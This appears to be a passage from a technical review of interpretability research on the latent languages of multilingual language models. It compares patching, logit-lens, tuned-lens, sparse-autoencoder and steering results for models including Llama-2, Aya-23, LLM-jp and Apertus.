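*Separating Tongue from Thought* did its most detailed patching on Llama-2-7B and repeated the most important test on Aya-23-8B. In the basic experiment, the last token's state goes from a run that translates "book" from German to Italian into one that translates "lemon" from French to Chinese. Over 200 such pairs of prompts, the answer depended on the layer:

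- From layers 0 to 11, the model still gave the Chinese word for "lemon", as if nothing had changed.
- From layers 12 to 16, it gave the Italian word for "lemon".
- From later layers, it gave the Italian word for "book".

In Llama-2, the last token's hidden state carries the output language from about layer 12 but the concept only from about layer 16. This experiment never produced "book" in Chinese, because the last token already carries the language by the time it carries the concept.

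To separate concept from language, the researchers copied the hidden state at the word to be translated instead of at the end of the prompt. They replaced it at a chosen layer and every later one. When the replacement started at any layer up to 15, the model gave the Chinese word for "book", so the concept came from one run and the language from the other. Starting later had little effect, because the last token had already received the relevant information from that position.

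The order in which the language and the concept appear may depend on the task. *Separating Tongue from Thought* cites a study by Fierro and colleagues of how models recall facts, which found the opposite order. According to Schut and colleagues, that study used EuroLLM, XGLM and mT5, so the training mix also differed. Both studies found that a concept and its language enter the last token's state at different layers.

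### Averaging a concept over several languages

These results have two possible explanations. The model may represent a concept independently of any language and then find the word for it in the output language. Alternatively, each hidden state may hold the concept in a form specific to its input language, and the model may have a separate translation routine for every pair of languages.

To decide between them, the researchers took the hidden states for one concept from five prompts in different languages, averaged them and copied the average into the French-to-Chinese run. The prompts gave the word in German, Dutch, Chinese, Spanish and Russian. If each state h_i is the sum of a concept part c and a language part l_i, the average is:

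(h_1 + … + h_5) / 5 = c + (l_1 + … + l_5) / 5

Averaging leaves the concept part unchanged if the concept and the language can be separated. If they can't, the average should be a mixture of five forms that suits none of the translation routines, and the model should do worse.

The probability of the correct Chinese word rose when the researchers used an average of hidden states from different languages instead of a single state. Averaging over five German-to-Italian prompts with different example words did not raise it, so the improvement came from combining languages. They report the same improvement in Aya-23-8B and in the other models they tested.

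One of the five prompts gave the word in Chinese, the language of the answer, so part of the gain may come from a state that already encoded the answer word. A run without the Chinese source prompt would rule this out.

The researchers also had models define a concept after copying the averaged state onto the word in a definition prompt. They used a sentence-similarity model to compare the results with dictionary definitions. In Llama-2-7B, the definitions were as good as those from an ordinary prompt or slightly better. The researchers report the same trends for Aya-23-8B writing in English, French and Chinese. For French, the source languages were Korean, Japanese, Estonian and Finnish, two of which Aya-23 does not officially support.

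These results are good evidence against the idea that the model represents each concept separately for each input language. They are weaker evidence against an English pivot, which neither of the two explanations covers. If all five prompts led the model to the English word "book", the average would still represent "book", and the model could still translate it into Chinese.

The gain from averaging suggests that the hidden states represent a concept rather than an English word. Averaging five slightly different estimates of a concept should give a better estimate, whereas averaging five copies of the same word should change nothing. But averaging could also help if the model sometimes arrived at the wrong English word, because it would correct some of those errors.

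Words with two meanings in English would make a better test. The study draws its concepts from a list of 200 picturable nouns that includes "match". The German word "Streichholz" means a match for lighting fires and cannot mean a football match. If Aya-23 passed through the English word, a state copied from "Streichholz" should sometimes make it produce the Chinese word for a sporting contest, which should happen rarely if the state held the concept directly.

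### Mixing two prompts about the same city

Schut and colleagues tested the same idea in Aya-23-35B using facts. Their prompts asked for the capital of a country, such as Canada, in English, French, German, Dutch or Mandarin. They took the hidden states for the same question in two languages and mixed them:

h(α) = α · h_Dutch + (1 − α) · h_English

If each state is the sum of a part for "Ottawa" and a part for the language, the mixture keeps all of the "Ottawa" part, because α and 1 − α add up to 1, and only the language part changes. As α rises from 0 to 1, the model should keep naming the right city but switch from English to Dutch.

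The experiment mixed hidden states for all ten pairs of the five languages tested in Aya-23, and also covered Llama-3.1, Mixtral and Gemma. Mixing the states caused no significant loss of accuracy. In most of the models, accuracy at each point lay between the model's accuracy in the two languages, and mixing mainly changed the language of the answer. All four models were most likely to answer in English, including Aya-23, which has the broadest language support.

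The accuracy result is weaker than it looks, because many capitals have the same name in several languages. "Ottawa" is spelled the same in English, French, German and Dutch. If two states from the last layer both give "Ottawa" the highest score, every mixture of them does too, because the output matrix is linear (leaving aside the rescaling step). This is true even if the two languages represent the fact quite differently. The argument doesn't hold exactly for earlier layers, because the layers after them are not linear, but the shared name still makes the test easier. The Mandarin pairs avoid this problem.

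The preference for English could also arise after the middle layers. Schut and colleagues point out that models sometimes answer in English when the prompt is in another language, but their analysis did not correct for this. As with BLOOM's concept neurons, the preference may reflect only a default output language. One test would be to mix states from two non-English prompts and count how often the answer comes out in English. Schut and colleagues ran six such pairs in Aya-23, but their charts show only the two languages in each mix, not English.

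They also used *causal tracing* to find where Aya-23-35B holds these facts. They added noise to the name of the country so that the model no longer gave the right capital, then restored the original hidden state at one position and layer:

effect = p(Ottawa | restored state) − p(Ottawa | noisy state)

A large effect means the restored state holds information the model needs. The layers with large effects were similar across languages, with one group in the middle layers at the country's name and another later, when the model retrieves the capital. But the model can store a fact in the same layers for two languages while using different representations, so this result is weaker evidence of a shared representation than the averaging test.

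### Steering in English

Schut and colleagues' strongest evidence for an English bias comes from steering. As in Wu and colleagues' test with "Good" and "Bad", they added a difference between hidden states to a layer while the model wrote. To make it write about animals, for example, they used the difference between sentences about animals and other sentences:

h ← h + γ · v

Here v is the steering vector and γ sets its strength. A second vector pushed the model towards the desired output language. The topic vectors were built from sentences in each of the five languages. A new sentence counted as a success if it contained the target word and did not break down into repetition.

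English vectors generally worked best, even when the model was writing in another language and the alternative was a vector built from that language. Schut and colleagues argue that vectors from all languages would work about equally well if the concept space were universal. They chart the success rates for each model and summarise them together. They don't compare the size of the English advantage in Aya-23 with its size in Gemma-2-27B, the most English-centred of the four. That comparison matters most for a balanced model like Aya-23, where an advantage that comes from English training text should be smaller.

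English vectors may work better partly because they capture the topic more cleanly. Aya-23 has a single token for 59 of the 75 English test words but for only 20 of the 64 German ones. A topic vector built from words split into pieces may be noisier, even if the model stores the topic in a language-neutral form. Mandarin could test this explanation. Most of the Mandarin test words are single tokens in Aya-23, so if this explanation is right, Mandarin vectors should work nearly as well as English ones.

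A vector averaged over several languages would be another useful comparison. If the English vectors work best because they contain less noise, the average should outperform them, as it outperformed the single states in the translation test. If the model's concepts are closest to English, the English vectors should still outperform the average.

Steering vectors for the same topic in two languages were also similar, with a cosine similarity of about 0.8, and adding the language vector brought them closer together. At that similarity, 64 per cent of one vector's squared length lies along the direction of the other, so most of the vector is common to the two languages.

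Schut and colleagues tuned the steering strengths on five held-out words and reported results for the best layers. Steering worked in 20 to 40 per cent of layers, and English vectors were the least sensitive to the choice of layer. Choosing the best layers should therefore have helped the other languages more than English, which makes the English advantage somewhat more convincing. Wu and colleagues' test on Llama showed no clear advantage for English.

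### Grammatical features

Translation tests mostly use nouns, but a model also has to represent grammar, such as whether a noun is plural. Brinkmann, Wendler and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Share Representations of Latent Grammatical Concepts*, looked for shared grammatical features in Aya-23-8B and Llama-3-8B, whose training text is more than 90 per cent English. They used a *sparse autoencoder*, a small network that rewrites a hidden state as a combination of a few features from a long list:

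x = b + f_1 v_1 + f_2 v_2 + … + ε

Each v is a feature's direction in activation space, each f is how active that feature is, b is a constant and ε is the part the autoencoder fails to reproduce. Most f values are zero for any given token. Features tend to have clearer meanings than neurons, which often respond to several unrelated things.

Brinkmann and colleagues worked at layer 16, the middle of both models, with text in the 23 languages that Aya-23 supports. For each grammatical concept and language, they trained a simple classifier to detect the concept from the hidden states. They then estimated how much each feature affected the classifier's answer and kept the 32 features with the largest effects. For this estimate they used attribution patching, which multiplies the change in a feature between two runs by the slope of the classifier's output with respect to that feature. This takes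 far less computation than patching every feature separately.

The lists for the same concept in different languages overlapped by up to 50 per cent, measured as shared features divided by all features on either list. At 50 per cent, two lists of 32 share about 21 features. The autoencoders have roughly 33,000 features, so two random lists would almost never share even one. One feature was among the most influential in all 15 languages that mark grammatical gender.

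The overlap was largely the same in Aya-23 and Llama-3, with a few exceptions such as negative polarity. Brinkmann and colleagues had suggested that a balanced training mix might lead a model to learn separate abstractions for each language and never merge them. Their results don't show this in Aya-23, nor do they show that it shares more of them across languages than Llama-3 does.

But the autoencoders may exaggerate the similarity, because Brinkmann and colleagues trained both on the Pile, a mostly English collection. An autoencoder trained this way is unlikely to learn a feature that appears only in Korean text, so the list will over-represent features that also occur in English. When they tested reconstruction in nine languages, the Llama-3 autoencoder recovered 93 per cent of the model's performance in English and 81 per cent in Chinese. Schut and colleagues avoided ready-made sparse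 autoencoders partly because of this bias towards English.

Removing features tests whether the classifiers depend on them. In Llama-3, average classifier accuracy fell to 61 per cent when Brinkmann and colleagues removed every feature shared by at least two languages, and to 64 per cent when they removed only the most widely shared quarter. A small set of very widely shared features therefore accounts for most of the drop, at least in Llama-3 and for these classifiers.

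In a translation test, they set a single feature to a high value while the model translated between English, French, German and Turkish. This often changed the tense, number or gender of the translation and seldom changed its other grammatical properties. For some concepts one feature was not enough, and extreme values sometimes made the model repeat itself. They also found that some features that strongly affected the classifier did not have a similar effect on the model's writing. The middle layers can therefore hold shared information that the model doesn't use when it writes.

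### Word order in mGPT and Aya Expanse

*Separating Syntax from Language* (2026) extends the patching method to word order. It covers mGPT, Llama-3-8B and Aya Expanse, a later Aya model whose pretraining mix is also unpublished. Most adjectives follow the noun in French ("voiture verte") but come before it in English and Dutch. The researchers copied states from a run that translates "the red chair" into Dutch to one that translates "the green car" into French. The next word showed which properties the copied state had changed. If it was "verte" instead of "voiture", only the word order had changed, because the French answer now started with the adjective.

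The table gives the largest rise in the probability of each kind of answer, averaged over language pairs, and the layer where it occurred.

| Model | New word order only | New word order and language | New word order, language and concept |
|---|---|---|---|
| mGPT, 1.3 billion parameters | 0.02 (layer 7) | 0.12 (layer 12) | 0.23 (layer 19) |
| Aya Expanse, 8 billion | 0.10 (layer 11) | 0.52 (layer 19) | 0.65 (layer 31) |
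| Llama-3, 8 billion | 0.09 (layer 14) | 0.21 (layer 16) | 0.55 (layer 25) |

In all three models, the word order changed first, then the language, then the concept. This order held in eight of nine combinations of model and grammatical construction. For mGPT, the evidence that word order comes first is very weak, because the rise was only 0.02 for this construction and 0.00 for the other two. The evidence that the language comes before the concept is stronger, and that order matches the Llama-2 result.

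With the logit lens, the researchers found English words in the middle layers of Aya Expanse and Llama-3 but no English signal in mGPT. English did not stand out in mGPT in the geometry probe either. The training-mix explanation predicts this, but mGPT is also much smaller than the other two models and translates poorly. Some of the prompts also involve Chinese, which is not on mGPT's list of training languages.

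In the other two models, the English words appeared in the word order of the target language. When Llama-3 translated the German for "the red apple" into French, the lens decoded "apple" before "red", because French puts the noun first. If the model had first drafted the phrase in English, "red" should have come first. This is good evidence against an English draft of the whole phrase, but it does not rule out a word-by-word pivot, in which the model selects the next concept and then represents it in English.

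Another 2026 patching study, *Language Defaults Before Content*, found that in Gemma 3, Qwen3.5 and Llama 3.1, a default English signal appears one layer before the content, and the final output language appears several layers later. It did not test any balanced models.

### Can a shared space be biased towards English?

Schut and colleagues present their findings as a challenge to the idea of a universal concept space, while Brinkmann and colleagues conclude that the internal common language may be concepts instead of English words. These positions are closer than they seem, because Brinkmann and colleagues also expect the concepts to be biased towards English in models trained mostly on English.

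A small bias in the hidden state is enough to make English dominate the lens. Suppose the state for "book" is the same whatever the input language, and the output matrix scores the English word at 12, the French word at 11 and the Chinese word at 10 (invented numbers). If those were the only candidates, the softmax would give English 67 per cent, French 24 per cent and Chinese 9 per cent. The lens would strongly favour English, though the French word scores nearly as high. Patching would work equally well from every input language, and the English steering vector would probably work best.

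The steering result is evidence against Aya-23 having a concept space that is equally close to every language, but not against it having a shared space that is closer to English. It is therefore compatible with the averaging result.

The kind of writing also matters. The translation tests ask for one word with one right answer, while Schut and colleagues let models write freely. They suggest that a model may hold a concept in several forms and use only some of them when it writes. This is consistent with Brinkmann and colleagues' observation that some features affect a classifier but not the writing. In free writing, the lens showed English mainly when the model was about to write a noun or verb, so the bias towards English may apply mostly to words that carry content.

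The mix of languages in the training data seems to affect a model's English bias more than it affects how much the model shares across languages. Grammatical features overlapped about as much in Aya-23 as in Llama-3, and averaging a concept over languages helped in every model tested, but the amount of English in the middle layers varied widely between models. The comparison for Aya-23 is indirect, because the English share of its training data is unknown and the autoencoder is biased towards features found in English text.

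## LLM-jp: half English, half Japanese

LLM-jp's developers trained it from scratch on nearly equal amounts of English and Japanese. If a model's pivot is its largest training language, LLM-jp should not have a fixed one. Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2025) found no fixed pivot in *What Language Do Non-English-Centric Large Language Models Think in?* When the model works in Japanese, the logit lens decodes Japanese from its middle layers and hardly any English. When it translates between other languages, the lens decodes English, Japanese, or one after the other, depending on the source and target languages.

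The paper is an extended version of the same group's 2024 study, which tested an older model, LLM-jp-13B v2.0. The 2025 version tested LLM-jp-3-13B. Both models have 13 billion parameters and 40 layers.

### How equal the halves are

For the older model, LLM-jp lists 132 billion Japanese tokens, 115 billion English tokens and 9 billion tokens of code. The newer model was trained on about eight times as much text. The *llm-jp-3-13b* page from the National Institute of Informatics, the Tokyo institute that hosts the project, gives a token count for each dataset. These counts add up to the following totals.

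| Training text | Billion tokens | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Japanese | 1,007 | 48.6% |
| English | 950 | 45.8% |
| Code | 114 | 5.5% |
| Chinese | 0.8 | 0.04% |
| Korean | 0.3 | 0.01% |

LLM-jp's listed training data includes no French dataset, and its Chinese text is all from Wikipedia. Llama-2 was trained on 2.6 billion tokens of Chinese, more than three times as much. A French-to-Chinese prompt therefore requires LLM-jp to translate between two languages it had little training in, although its English web text probably contains some French.

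In *Toward LLMs Beyond English-Centric Development*, Takase and Honda (2026) gave the 1.8-billion-parameter LLM-jp-3 only a start token, had it write 100,000 texts and identified the language of each. English made up 63.4 per cent and Japanese 36.4 per cent. Takase and Honda use such samples to estimate a model's training mix, but the developers' own token counts for LLM-jp-3 show slightly more Japanese than English.

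LLM-jp may favor English when unprompted because unprompted text reflects the number of training documents in each language, as it probably does in BLOOM. The Japanese half includes 237 billion tokens from PDFs, which tend to be long, so it may contain fewer documents than the English half. The language identifier may also have counted code as English. Either way, LLM-jp's default output language seems to be English, so the Japanese in its middle layers is harder to explain as a default.

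### Prompts and scoring

Zhong and colleagues used a database that compares Japanese and Chinese vocabulary to choose 166 words that are written differently in the two languages. GPT-4 translated the words into English and French, and the researchers corrected its mistakes. They then put the words into cloze prompts and translation prompts. Each cloze prompt has two solved examples followed by a definition with the defined word missing, such as "'__' is the art of sound that can be heard". Each translation prompt has four solved examples followed by a word to translate.

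They ran the same prompts on Llama-2 and on Swallow, a Llama-2 model trained further on text that was 90 per cent Japanese and 10 per cent English.

Wendler and colleagues scored a single token for each answer. Zhong and colleagues score the whole word by multiplying the lens's probabilities for its tokens at the same layer, so words with more tokens tend to score lower. If the lens gives every token a probability of 0.5 (an invented number), a one-token word scores 0.5 and a six-token word scores 0.016. A two-character word needs six tokens if the model has no token for either character and has to spell each as three bytes. This happens more often in Llama-2, which has 32,000 vocabulary entries, than in LLM-jp-3-13B, which has about 99,600, judging by the size of its embedding matrices. LLM-jp-13B v2.0's vocabulary combined 60,000 Japanese entries with 40,000 English ones, the same ratio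 as in the earlier tokenizer v2.1 that *LLM-jp* describes. Two models with the same internal preference between languages could therefore get different scores, with Japanese scoring lower in Llama-2 because its words take more tokens there.

Swallow also has whole-word Japanese tokens, including the 30 words used in the 2024 version of the study. English nevertheless remains strong in its middle layers, which is partial evidence that vocabulary alone doesn't produce LLM-jp's pattern.

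### Japanese in, Japanese out

On the Japanese cloze prompts, the English answer led in Llama-2's middle layers and the Japanese answer overtook it in the late layers. In Swallow, both languages appeared, with Japanese present in the early layers. In LLM-jp, Japanese led from the early layers onwards and English had minimal probability.

LLM-jp was trained on 950 billion tokens of English, so it could have learned to route Japanese through English, but the lens shows almost no sign that it did. Japanese is not a pivot here, because the prompt and the answer are both in Japanese.

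### Translating between four languages

The translation prompts cover English, French, Chinese and Japanese, each as source and as target. In four of the sixteen combinations, the model only has to repeat a word. For each combination, Zhong and colleagues plotted the probability of the answer in English, Japanese and the target language from layer 15 upwards.

For a fixed source language, Japanese became more probable in the later middle layers as the target language changed from English to French to Chinese to Japanese. For a fixed target language, a source language closer to Japanese made Japanese more probable in the earlier middle layers.

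Zhong and colleagues call this pattern a "Probabilistic Cascade". The probability of the latent language closer to the source peaks first, followed by that of the latent language closer to the target, and then that of the target language. When translating French to Chinese, the order should be English, Japanese, Chinese. When translating Chinese to French, it should be Japanese, English, French. Llama-2 shows English in both cases. Swallow shows English and Japanese side by side, while LLM-jp tends to favour one at a time.

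Their worked example is the French word "préparation", which the model has to translate into Chinese as 准备. For each model they show the token that the lens ranks highest at every layer from 20 onwards:

- Llama-2's middle layers decode to "prepar", the start of the English word.
- Swallow's middle layers decode to both "prepar" and 準備, the Japanese word.
- LLM-jp's middle layers decode to 準備.
- The Chinese answer comes last. A model with no token for 准 has to start with the first of the character's three bytes, which thousands of other characters share.

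LLM-jp therefore uses Japanese as a pivot in the strict sense. The example does not show the English stage that the cascade predicts for a French source. That stage may have come before layer 20, where the chart starts, or LLM-jp may have skipped it for this word.

Traditional Chinese also writes this word 準備. The same overlap makes Japanese hard to identify in Aya-23, but LLM-jp was trained on more than 1,200 times as much Japanese as Chinese, so here 準備 is very probably the Japanese word. "Music" would have been a clearer example, because Japanese (音楽), Simplified Chinese (音乐) and Traditional Chinese (音樂) all write it differently.

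### Two pivots or the nearer of two

Zhong and colleagues conclude that the model activates whichever latent language is most similar to the source or target. Testing a model with only two strong languages can't show much more than that. French is closer to English, Chinese shares characters with Japanese, and the translation tests include no language that is far from both. A model that selects a pivot for each task would produce these curves, but so would a model with one shared concept space if the lens decoded the closest word from the model's two strong languages.

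A third explanation is that 準備 and 准备 may have similar rows in the output matrix, because they mean the same thing and appear in similar contexts. As a hidden state moves towards 准备, the score of 準備 would also rise, and it could rise first because the model was trained on much more Japanese than Chinese. The lens would then show Japanese even though no later layer uses the Japanese word.

Words that look alike but differ in meaning could distinguish between these explanations, as the English word "match" could for Aya-23. The Japanese word for a letter, 手紙, means toilet paper in Chinese. If LLM-jp passed through the Japanese word when translating the French "lettre" into Chinese, it should sometimes give the Chinese word for toilet paper.

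*Do LLMs Need to Think in One Language?* (2025) provides some evidence that similarity is not the only factor. The researchers asked LLM-jp-3 questions about geography and culture in Japanese, English or Chinese. Before each question, they put filler text about a region's culture in one of the three languages. The filler took up 20 to 100 per cent of the maximum input length. They applied the logit lens to the later half of the layers and ran language-identification software on the tokens. They then assigned one latent language to each setting, using a score based on how stable each language was from layer to layer. The table gives counts of these settings.

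| Language of the question | Latent language Japanese | Latent language English | Latent language Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|
| Japanese | 9 | 1 | 0 |
| English | 3 | 12 | 0 |
| Chinese | 3 | 6 | 1 |

In Qwen2.5, a Chinese company's model that the same study tested, the latent language was English in 33 of 35 settings. LLM-jp-3 switched latent language much more often. For Chinese questions, though, it switched to English more often than to Japanese. All three Japanese cases came after Chinese filler text, while after English filler text the latent language was English in four of five cases. The latent language therefore seems to depend on the surrounding text as well as the languages of the question and answer.

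This is weaker evidence than the translation curves. LLM-jp-3 answered at most 7 per cent of the Chinese questions correctly. Software that identifies the language of a single token will also often confuse Chinese with Japanese, though that can't easily explain the English.

Takase and Honda's maths results also don't fit a simple rule that a model does best with the language most similar to the input. They gave a later instruction-tuned LLM-jp model school maths problems in 11 languages, with solved examples whose reasoning was in English, Chinese or Japanese. On French problems, it got 64.4 per cent right with Japanese reasoning and 54.0 per cent with English reasoning, although English is much closer to French. Even on English problems, it did better with Japanese reasoning (77.6 against 57.2 per cent). Llama-3.1-8B did better on average with English reasoning. These tests measured written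 reasoning rather than hidden states, and instruction tuning may explain LLM-jp's preference for Japanese. For the tuned version of LLM-jp-3, the National Institute of Informatics lists seven Japanese instruction datasets and only one in English.

### Questions about "our country"

Zhong and colleagues also tested whether the latent language affects what a model answers. They wrote 49 questions whose answers depend on the country, such as what its highest mountain or official language is. They asked each model about the United States in English and about Japan in Japanese, and recorded the two answers. They then replaced the country's name with "our country" and tracked the probability of both answers through the layers.

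When the question was in Japanese, Llama-2 favoured the American answer in most of the middle layers and switched to the Japanese one only near the end. LLM-jp and Swallow began favouring the Japanese answer in earlier layers. When the question was in English, all three favoured the American answer. LLM-jp's answer therefore follows the language of the question.

These curves mix content with language, because the American answer is always in English and the Japanese answer always in Japanese. The cloze test showed that Llama-2's middle layers favour English words and LLM-jp's favour Japanese words, so a model with no cultural leaning could produce the same curves. To separate content from language, the researchers would also need to track the American answer written in Japanese and the Japanese answer written in English.

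Individual examples are more convincing. When the researchers asked in Japanese for the official language of "our country", Llama-2's final answer was 英語, the Japanese word for English. The answer was in the right language but still fitted an English-speaking country. In the 2024 version, the researchers named Japan explicitly and asked when its school year starts. Llama-2's middle layers favoured September, the usual month in the United States, and the correct answer, April, appeared only in later layers. LLM-jp's middle layers did not favour the American answer.

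These examples suggest that Llama-2's use of English in its middle layers can also bring in facts common in English text, and that balanced training reduces this effect. However, Swallow did nearly as well as LLM-jp on the Japanese questions, so a model can gain much of the benefit from further training on Japanese, even if it didn't start with an equal mix of the two languages.

### Other bilingual models

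Zhong and colleagues repeated the tests on bilingual models for French, Chinese and Arabic. The French model, Lucie-7B, has the most closely matched training shares, with 33.3 per cent English, 32.1 per cent French and 34.6 per cent other text. Unlike the other bilingual models, it sometimes gave the English answer a higher probability than the French one on cloze prompts in French. The researchers attribute this to the word list, in which some English answers are also valid French words, so the test counts some French as English. In translation, French was more probable in Lucie's middle layers than in those of a French model built on the mainly English Mistral, and the researchers describe Lucie's pattern as more balanced. The overlapping words affect this comparison too, so Lucie is not clear evidence for or against the LLM-jp result.

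*CroissantLLM* (Faysse, Fernandes and colleagues, 2024) presents another French-English model as "truly bilingual". Nobody appears to have published a latent-language test of the model. Zhong and colleagues cite the paper once as the source for Lucie, which is a separate model.

The training text of Jais, the Arabic-English model, is less balanced, at 59.0 per cent English and 29.4 per cent Arabic. But Zhong and colleagues count Jais among the models that rely mainly on their own language in the cloze test and use little English. If they are right, English can make up twice as much of the training text as Arabic without becoming the latent language for Arabic input. They could not check GPT-4's Arabic translations by hand, though, and the Arabic answers had low probabilities.

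Baichuan-2 showed the same cascade as LLM-jp, with Chinese in place of Japanese. Wu and colleagues, who treated the model as mostly Chinese, had found that its middle layers decoded closer to Chinese even for English input. Zhong and colleagues class it as balanced but note that its developers have not disclosed how much of its training data is in each language. Without those proportions, the two results can't show how much more Chinese than English the data must contain before Chinese replaces English as the latent language.

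## EuroLLM and Apertus: three probes on the same hidden states

English makes up about 48 per cent of EuroLLM-9B's training text and about 56 per cent of Apertus's, compared with half of LLM-jp's and 90 per cent of Llama-2's. Only Bayazit and colleagues appear to have published a test of the latent language of either EuroLLM or Apertus. They found that English competes less with the target language in Apertus-8B than in Llama-2-7B or Aya-23-8B, but they do not discuss a separate result for EuroLLM.

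Their main finding is that the amount of English that appears in a model's middle layers depends partly on the probe. They applied the logit lens, the tuned lens and a geometry probe to the same hidden states, in up to 12 models and 27 languages, and the three probes often gave different latent languages.

### Four measures

Each probe turns a hidden state into a distribution q over a list of candidate languages. Bayazit and colleagues compare these distributions with four measures, which they compute for each prompt and average at each layer.

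- *Entropy* is how widely the distribution spreads: H = −(the sum of q(ℓ) log q(ℓ) over all candidate languages). It is 0 when one language has all the probability and about 4.75 bits when 27 languages have equal amounts.
- *Dominance* is the highest probability any language receives: D = max q(ℓ).
- *Pivot rate*, as before, counts the prompts whose top language is not the task's own. In ordinary text, the task's own language is that of the prompt.
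- *Agreement* is the fraction of prompts for which two probes have the same top language.

In the example below, which uses invented numbers, the three probes read one hidden state from a Turkish question.

| Probe | Turkish | English | French | Entropy | Dominance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logit lens | 0.20 | 0.70 | 0.10 | 1.16 bits | 0.70 |
| Tuned lens | 0.90 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.57 bits | 0.90 |
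| Geometry probe | 0.35 | 0.25 | 0.40 | 1.56 bits | 0.40 |

The logit lens shows a pivot to English, the geometry probe shows a pivot to French, and the tuned lens shows no pivot. The French pivot is marginal, because Turkish is only 0.05 behind. To exclude such near-ties, Bayazit and colleagues sometimes count only *confident pivots*, where the top language has a probability of at least 0.6. Only the English pivot in this example would count.

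The measures also depend on how many languages are on the list. When the list grew from 9 languages to 21, dominance generally fell and the pivot rate rose, because the same probability was spread over more languages. Pivot rates from studies with different lists are therefore not directly comparable.

### Translating known words

Bayazit and colleagues first used the logit lens on prompts with a known answer, much like the "fleur" prompt for Llama-2. They built 16,146 translation prompts, which equals 69 concepts times 9 target languages times 26 source languages, so the test probably covers only 69 concepts, repeated across language pairs.

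In Llama-2, Aya-23 and Apertus, the answer words had little probability in the early layers and most in the late ones. When English was neither the source nor the target language, so that any English would be a pivot, Llama-2 often gave the English word a fairly high probability across the layers. The English word was less probable in Aya-23 and even less so in Apertus, where the target word's probability rose earlier and was more consistently the highest towards the final layers.

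The difference was also clear when the models had to fill in a word missing from a text, where Llama-2 and Aya-23 spread their probability over several languages. Every model had sharper peaks when repeating a word, probably because the word is already in the prompt.

This order fits the idea that a smaller English share means a weaker English pivot, but Aya-23's share is unpublished, so only Llama-2 and Apertus can be compared. Those two also differ in how much text they were trained on. Hernández-Cano and colleagues trained Apertus on 15 trillion tokens, of which about 8.4 trillion were English, nearly five times as many English tokens as Llama-2 saw. A large amount of English evidently does not produce a strong English signal by itself. But Apertus also saw about 6 trillion tokens in other languages, at least 30 times as many as Llama-2. Its weaker English signal could come from the lower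 proportion of English or from the much larger amount of text in other languages.

### Exam questions and the choice of probe

For ordinary text, which has no known answer word, Bayazit and colleagues used 882 questions in ten languages other than English from INCLUDE, a benchmark of exam questions about regional knowledge. They read the hidden states over five positions starting from the middle of each question.

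For the two lenses, they generated short continuations from each intermediate layer and identified the language of the text with GlotLID. The geometry probe resembled the one Shani and Basirat applied to BLOOM and modeled each language as a Gaussian cloud at each layer.

The raw logit lens gave English far more probability than the other two probes did, and more than it did in the translation test. The tuned lens moved most of the probability to the language of the question. The geometry probe also favoured that language, most visibly from halfway to three-quarters of the way through the network. The logit lens and the geometry probe differed most for models such as Llama-3.1-8B, where the lens showed strong English while the geometry probe already favoured the language of the question. The probes were closer for Apertus, where both the logit lens and the geometry probe gave English little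 probability in the late layers.

Some of the English found with the raw lens may be an error in language identification. Bayazit and colleagues note that the decoded text is hard to interpret in some models. They still label it with GlotLID and then rescale the candidate languages' scores to add up to 1, so a string of meaningless word fragments in Latin script could count as English. Similar software detected German in BLOOM, whose training languages do not include German.

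But the raw lens does not produce English in every model. In *Separating Syntax from Language*, it showed no English signal in mGPT, and Zhong and colleagues decoded almost pure Japanese from LLM-jp's middle layers. So even if the lens is biased, its results also depend on the model.

The tuned lens has the opposite problem. Because it learns to predict the model's final output, it may hide an English stage, a concern Wendler and colleagues had raised. Bayazit and colleagues trained their tuned lenses on equal amounts of web text in 27 languages, so at most one training example in 27 was English. This mix is fairer to the other languages than the mostly English text used to train BLOOM's tuned lens, but it gave the lens very little training in decoding English. The result shows only that a simple correction can recover the language of the final output from the middle layers.

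The geometry probe also favours the language of the question, because it fits the Hindi cloud at each layer to the hidden states of Hindi sentences, wherever the model has moved them. The tuned lens and the geometry probe therefore share a bias that has little to do with a pivot, so their agreement against the logit lens is weaker evidence than agreement between two independent probes would be.

Bayazit and colleagues do not say which probe is right. They point out that a latent language has no ground truth to check against, and they ran no causal interventions, such as activation patching.

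*Language Defaults Before Content* reports such an intervention on Llama-3.1-8B, one of the models with the widest gap between the probes, though most of the work was on Gemma-3-4B, which has 34 layers. The researchers copied the hidden state at the end of one translation prompt into a run on another, one layer at a time. States from prompts that asked for English began to switch the output to English at layers 15 to 16. States from a different sentence worked just as well, as did an average over many sentences, so the switch did not depend on what the sentence said. For other target languages, the corresponding change came only at around layer 24. The same sequence appeared in Llama-3.1, at different layers.

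This supports the logit lens on one point. Middle layers can hold an English signal that affects what the model writes, and it appears before the signal for any other language. However, the copied states came from the end of a translation prompt that asked for English, not from the middle of an exam question.

### Where Apertus's hidden states lie

Bayazit and colleagues also separated the geometry probe's pivots to English from those to other languages. Llama-2 had both. Aya-23 had a marked but temporary rise in pivots to English, while Apertus's pivots were almost all to other languages.

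This is weak evidence that Apertus uses several non-English pivots. Its dominance was low through the early and middle layers and rose only near the end, so the top language in those layers usually had a small lead. For the INCLUDE questions, the 11 candidates are the ten question languages and English. A probe that could not tell them apart and picked one at random would report a pivot for 10 questions out of 11, and nine-tenths of those pivots would be to a language other than English. Apertus's result is close to this pattern, which language-neutral middle layers would also produce.

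The same caution applies to another of their observations about models like Apertus. Under the geometry probe, a single language that is neither English nor the question's language can receive more probability than the question's language. They compare the question's language with the highest of the nine others, which would come out ahead 90 per cent of the time if the ten languages differed only by chance.

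Chance is a less plausible explanation for Aya-23's English pivots, because a random choice would not favour English at some layers and then stop. The result is notable because this probe generally gives English little weight, and it agrees with the decoding results, where a large minority of Aya-23's words were English. The pivots could still be an artifact of the clouds' shapes. Hindi's lead in BLOOM may have come from a wide Hindi cloud, and a wide English cloud would have the same effect here.

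In OLMo-2, an open model trained mostly on English, dominance instead stayed high through nearly the whole network, so each language kept its own region. OPT-6.7B, another mostly English model, had also mixed its languages little. In Llama-2, however, dominance dropped sharply in the early layers before recovering. Training mostly on English therefore does not seem to determine whether a model keeps its languages apart.

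Bayazit and colleagues improved on the BLOOM experiment by fitting the clouds on 100 sentences per language and testing them on other sentences. But they kept its 98 per cent rule, which had left two directions in the larger BLOOM models. They do not report how many directions it left in Apertus or Aya-23. If only a few remained in the middle layers, the low dominance there may not reflect the rest of the hidden state.

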